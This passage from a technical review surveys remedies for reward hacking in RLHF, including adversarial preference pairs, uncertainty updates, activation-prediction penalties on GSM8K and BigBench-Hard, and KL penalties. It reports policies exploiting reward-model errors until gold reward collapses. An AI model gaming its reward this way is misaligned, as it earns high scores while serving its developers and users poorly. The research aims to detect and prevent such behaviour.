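Adversarial examples are another source of training data. Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 pairs in which an ordinary response beats an adversarial one, without asking annotators to judge them. After two rounds, their attack no longer succeeded, and policies kept improving on the starting model for two to three times as many steps. The best policy was only slightly better than before, and the process took 672 GPU-hours instead of 224. Adding more than about 1,000 pairs made the results worse, possibly because the adversarial responses were too similar to one another.

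Updating the data matrix M makes sense only with new labels. Adding the policy's unlabelled responses to M would shrink their uncertainty widths even though nobody had judged them. New labelled comparisons improve both the reward head and M. Zhang and colleagues keep M fixed during policy training, so their experiments don't test this remedy.

Intermediate layers might help with encoder errors, because they may retain differences that the last layer has lost. *From Curiosity to Caution* trains a small network to predict the reward model's internal activations on ordinary responses, and subtracts the prediction error from the reward. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, choosing the answer with the highest reward out of 512 gave 71.5% accuracy, and subtracting the prediction error raised this to 81.1%. But choosing the answer with the lowest prediction error, ignoring reward, gave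 80.3%, so most of the gain came from picking typical answers. On BigBench-Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, choosing by prediction error alone gave 22.1% accuracy, and adding the reward halved this to 11.0%. These experiments test selection among existing answers, not reinforcement learning, in which a policy could learn to write bad answers with typical activations.

A KL penalty needs no information about where the errors are, so it is useful against errors that every estimate misses. It is the most thoroughly tested of these remedies, and uncertainty methods don't replace it. With a KL coefficient of 0.001, SignCert-PO's gold reward collapsed just as Dr.GRPO's did. The penalty works less well when the preference data come from other models, since staying close to the SFT model then doesn't mean staying close to the data.
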